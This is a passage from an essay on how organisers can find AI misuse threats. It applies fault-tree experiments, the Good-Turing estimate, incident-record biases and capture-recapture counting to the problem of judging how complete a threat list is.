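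Other students saw a tree with three branches missing, which in one version were the starting system, ignition and mischief. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved those failures into "all other problems", raising it from 7.8 to 46.8 (7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1). The students raised it only to 14.0.

| Who saw a shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" out of 100 | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
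| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Students who saw the shortened tree attributed 86% of failures to its three remaining branches, while students who saw the full tree attributed only 53% to them. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list of AI threats could likewise make AI as a whole look safer.

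Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. Removing the three branches should have moved 38.1 failures into "other" for the mechanics. They moved 15.5, or 41% of that number, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

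An organiser's best response depends on why people fail to adjust for missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the missing causes don't come to mind, a warning that the list is incomplete won't help much, and the organiser needs people who can supply those causes. If the labels are ambiguous, people may be filing an ignition fault under "battery", which is fairly harmless because they have still counted it. If readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, a company's official list of threats could mislead them more than an anonymous one.

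OpenAI's call closely resembled the experiments. It offered four categories "or another category", which served the same purpose as "all other problems". But the students were dividing up failures, while OpenAI's entrants were thinking of new ones, so the experiments apply most directly to people who use a contest's results. A risk team that treats nine winning titles as its list of dangers will probably underestimate the dangers that aren't on it.

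### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much more a crowd has to offer. Sort the entries by type and count the types that appear exactly once. If *f*₁ is that count and *n* is the number of entries, the chance that the next entry will be of a new type is roughly

*f*₁ / *n*

If 12 of 400 entries are each the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next entry will be of a new type is 12/400, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma codes during the Second World War.

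To see why it works, we can pick one of the 400 entries at random and treat it as the last to arrive. It would have been new to the organiser only if none of the other 399 shared its type. This is true of 12 entries, so the chance is 3%. The next real entry should have about the same chance of being new, provided it comes from the same sort of person answering the same question.

*STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing and gives the expected wait as one divided by the estimate. At 3%, the organiser would expect to read about 33 more entries before seeing something new. The paper also cites a proof that the mean squared error is less than 1/*n*, which for 400 entries means a typical error of under five percentage points. That bound is rather loose for an estimate of 3%, but the method is usually more accurate in practice.

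Small estimates need care. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) discusses a result by Ohannessian and Dahleh, who showed that the estimate can fail to converge when the error is measured in proportion to the true value. An organiser can safely read an estimate of 3% as "low", but can't assume that the true value is twice as high as it would be for an estimate of 1.5%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the organiser sorts the entries. If "fraud" is a single type, few entries will be the only one of their type. Splitting it into romance fraud, invoice fraud and thirty others might raise the number of one-off entries from 12 to 40, and the estimate from 3% to 10%, even though the entries are the same. The organiser should therefore settle the types before counting.

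Even a perfect estimate would show only how many of the scenarios the crowd would submit are already on the list, not how complete the list is. If the rules exclude accidents, the next entry won't describe one either, however many dangerous accidents are possible. *STADS* makes the same point about software, where the guarantee covers only flaws that the testing process can detect.

*NOVA* (2026), which studies how AI systems discover knowledge, also distinguishes between the chance that the next sample differs from the current batch and the chance that it is both valid and missing from everything found so far. In a contest, an entry could be the first of its type submitted and still describe something that the organiser's staff wrote down last year, or something that wouldn't work. The chance that the next entry describes something workable that the organiser didn't already know may therefore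 be well below 3%.

The estimate still helps the organiser decide what to do next. An estimate of 20% is a good reason to extend the deadline. At 1%, more entries from the same people would mostly add to the reading, and the money would be better spent on asking different people or a different question. Outsiders can't make the calculation for the 2023 contest because OpenAI has never published a count of entries by type.

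### What incident records leave out

Unlike scenarios, incidents really happened, but an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, works out that AI was involved and reports it. Suppose 5% of 1,000 AI-assisted scams get recorded, along with 80% of 100 AI-assisted break-ins. The database would hold 50 scams and 80 break-ins, so break-ins would look more common.

Clumsy attacks are the easiest to notice. Martin reports that current AI hacking software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that the NCSC warns this may change if later versions are designed to prioritize stealth. If it does, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the actual number rises.

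Deciding whether AI was involved can be harder. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. Even telling an attack from an accident can be difficult. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, outages disrupted services across the United States, and Skinner says officials attributed most of them to technical problems. Reports may also leave out the details a risk team most needs. The FBI, for example, didn't name the agencies that attackers had targeted.

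Records also lag behind events. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that as of 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks going back to September. The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing, but together they suggest that a rise can go unrecognised for a month or two.

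AI companies' own records are more detailed but cover less. Anthropic analysed accounts involved in cyber misuse up to March 2026 and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the data omits people who evaded both. It also omits anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer, and Casper and Mindermann say such models play a part in many misuse incidents.

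The way Anthropic sorted the actions could also hide novelty. It matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods. This makes the results easy to compare with other research, but an analyst who finds a new method may file it under the nearest familiar heading.

Databases compiled from news reports reflect what the press chooses to cover. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers over alternate months of a year. The papers ran 528 articles about homicide and one about emphysema, a lung disease that killed about 15% more Americans than homicide. People's estimates of how often various causes kill correlated closely with the coverage, even after the researchers accounted for the true death rates. However, editors may have been following their readers' interests as well as shaping them.

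This bias affects the comparison with the 2023 contest, because contest judges and newspaper editors may favor the same kinds of events. If both favor sudden, vivid ones, the contest will appear to have predicted the record well, even though slow harms are missing from both the contest and the record.

### Other ways of finding threats

Interviews would probably help most with harms that people have experienced but would never write up for a contest. An investigator could describe how AI has changed an ordinary case without having to play the attacker or design an experiment, and the interviewer could ask what happened next. Victims could describe harm that built up over months. Both might speak more freely if the organiser promised to keep the details private.

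The weakness of interviews is that experience limits what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study that called people living on flood plains "prisoners of their experience". Local managers tended not to worry about losses greater than those from the worst recent flood. A fraud investigator may be just as reluctant to imagine a fraud ten times larger than any so far, and a contest entrant with no experience might do better.

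Vetted expert panels can discuss subjects too sensitive for a public call, such as biological weapons. Judging by the mechanics, their members are also likely to notice more of what is missing from a list. But experts can be far too confident. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors unrelated, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time.

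The fault-tree results suggest an easy precaution, which is to have panel members write down the threats they can think of before they see the organiser's list. Otherwise they may spend the meeting dividing up the threats already on that list.

Incident data would show how often each misuse occurs, which neither a contest nor a panel can do. It can also reveal harms that no judge would have found interesting, which may have been true of nudification in 2023. Casper and Mindermann recommend shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and research into how often image-based abuse occurs. But better reporting makes a harm appear to grow, so anyone reading the trend needs to know when the reporting changed. Incident data also can't give warning of a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened before.

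Using two of these methods at once has a further benefit, because their overlap gives an idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Say a contest finds 40 types of threat, interviews find 30, and 12 appear in both. The contest found 12 of the 30 types that came up in interviews, or 40%. If it found 40% of all types, the total is about

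40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two methods have found 58 of the estimated 100 threat types (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42. (The figures are invented.) The calculation assumes that threats found in the contest are no more likely than others to come up in an interview. But both methods probably favour familiar threats, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the number still missing would probably be higher than 42.
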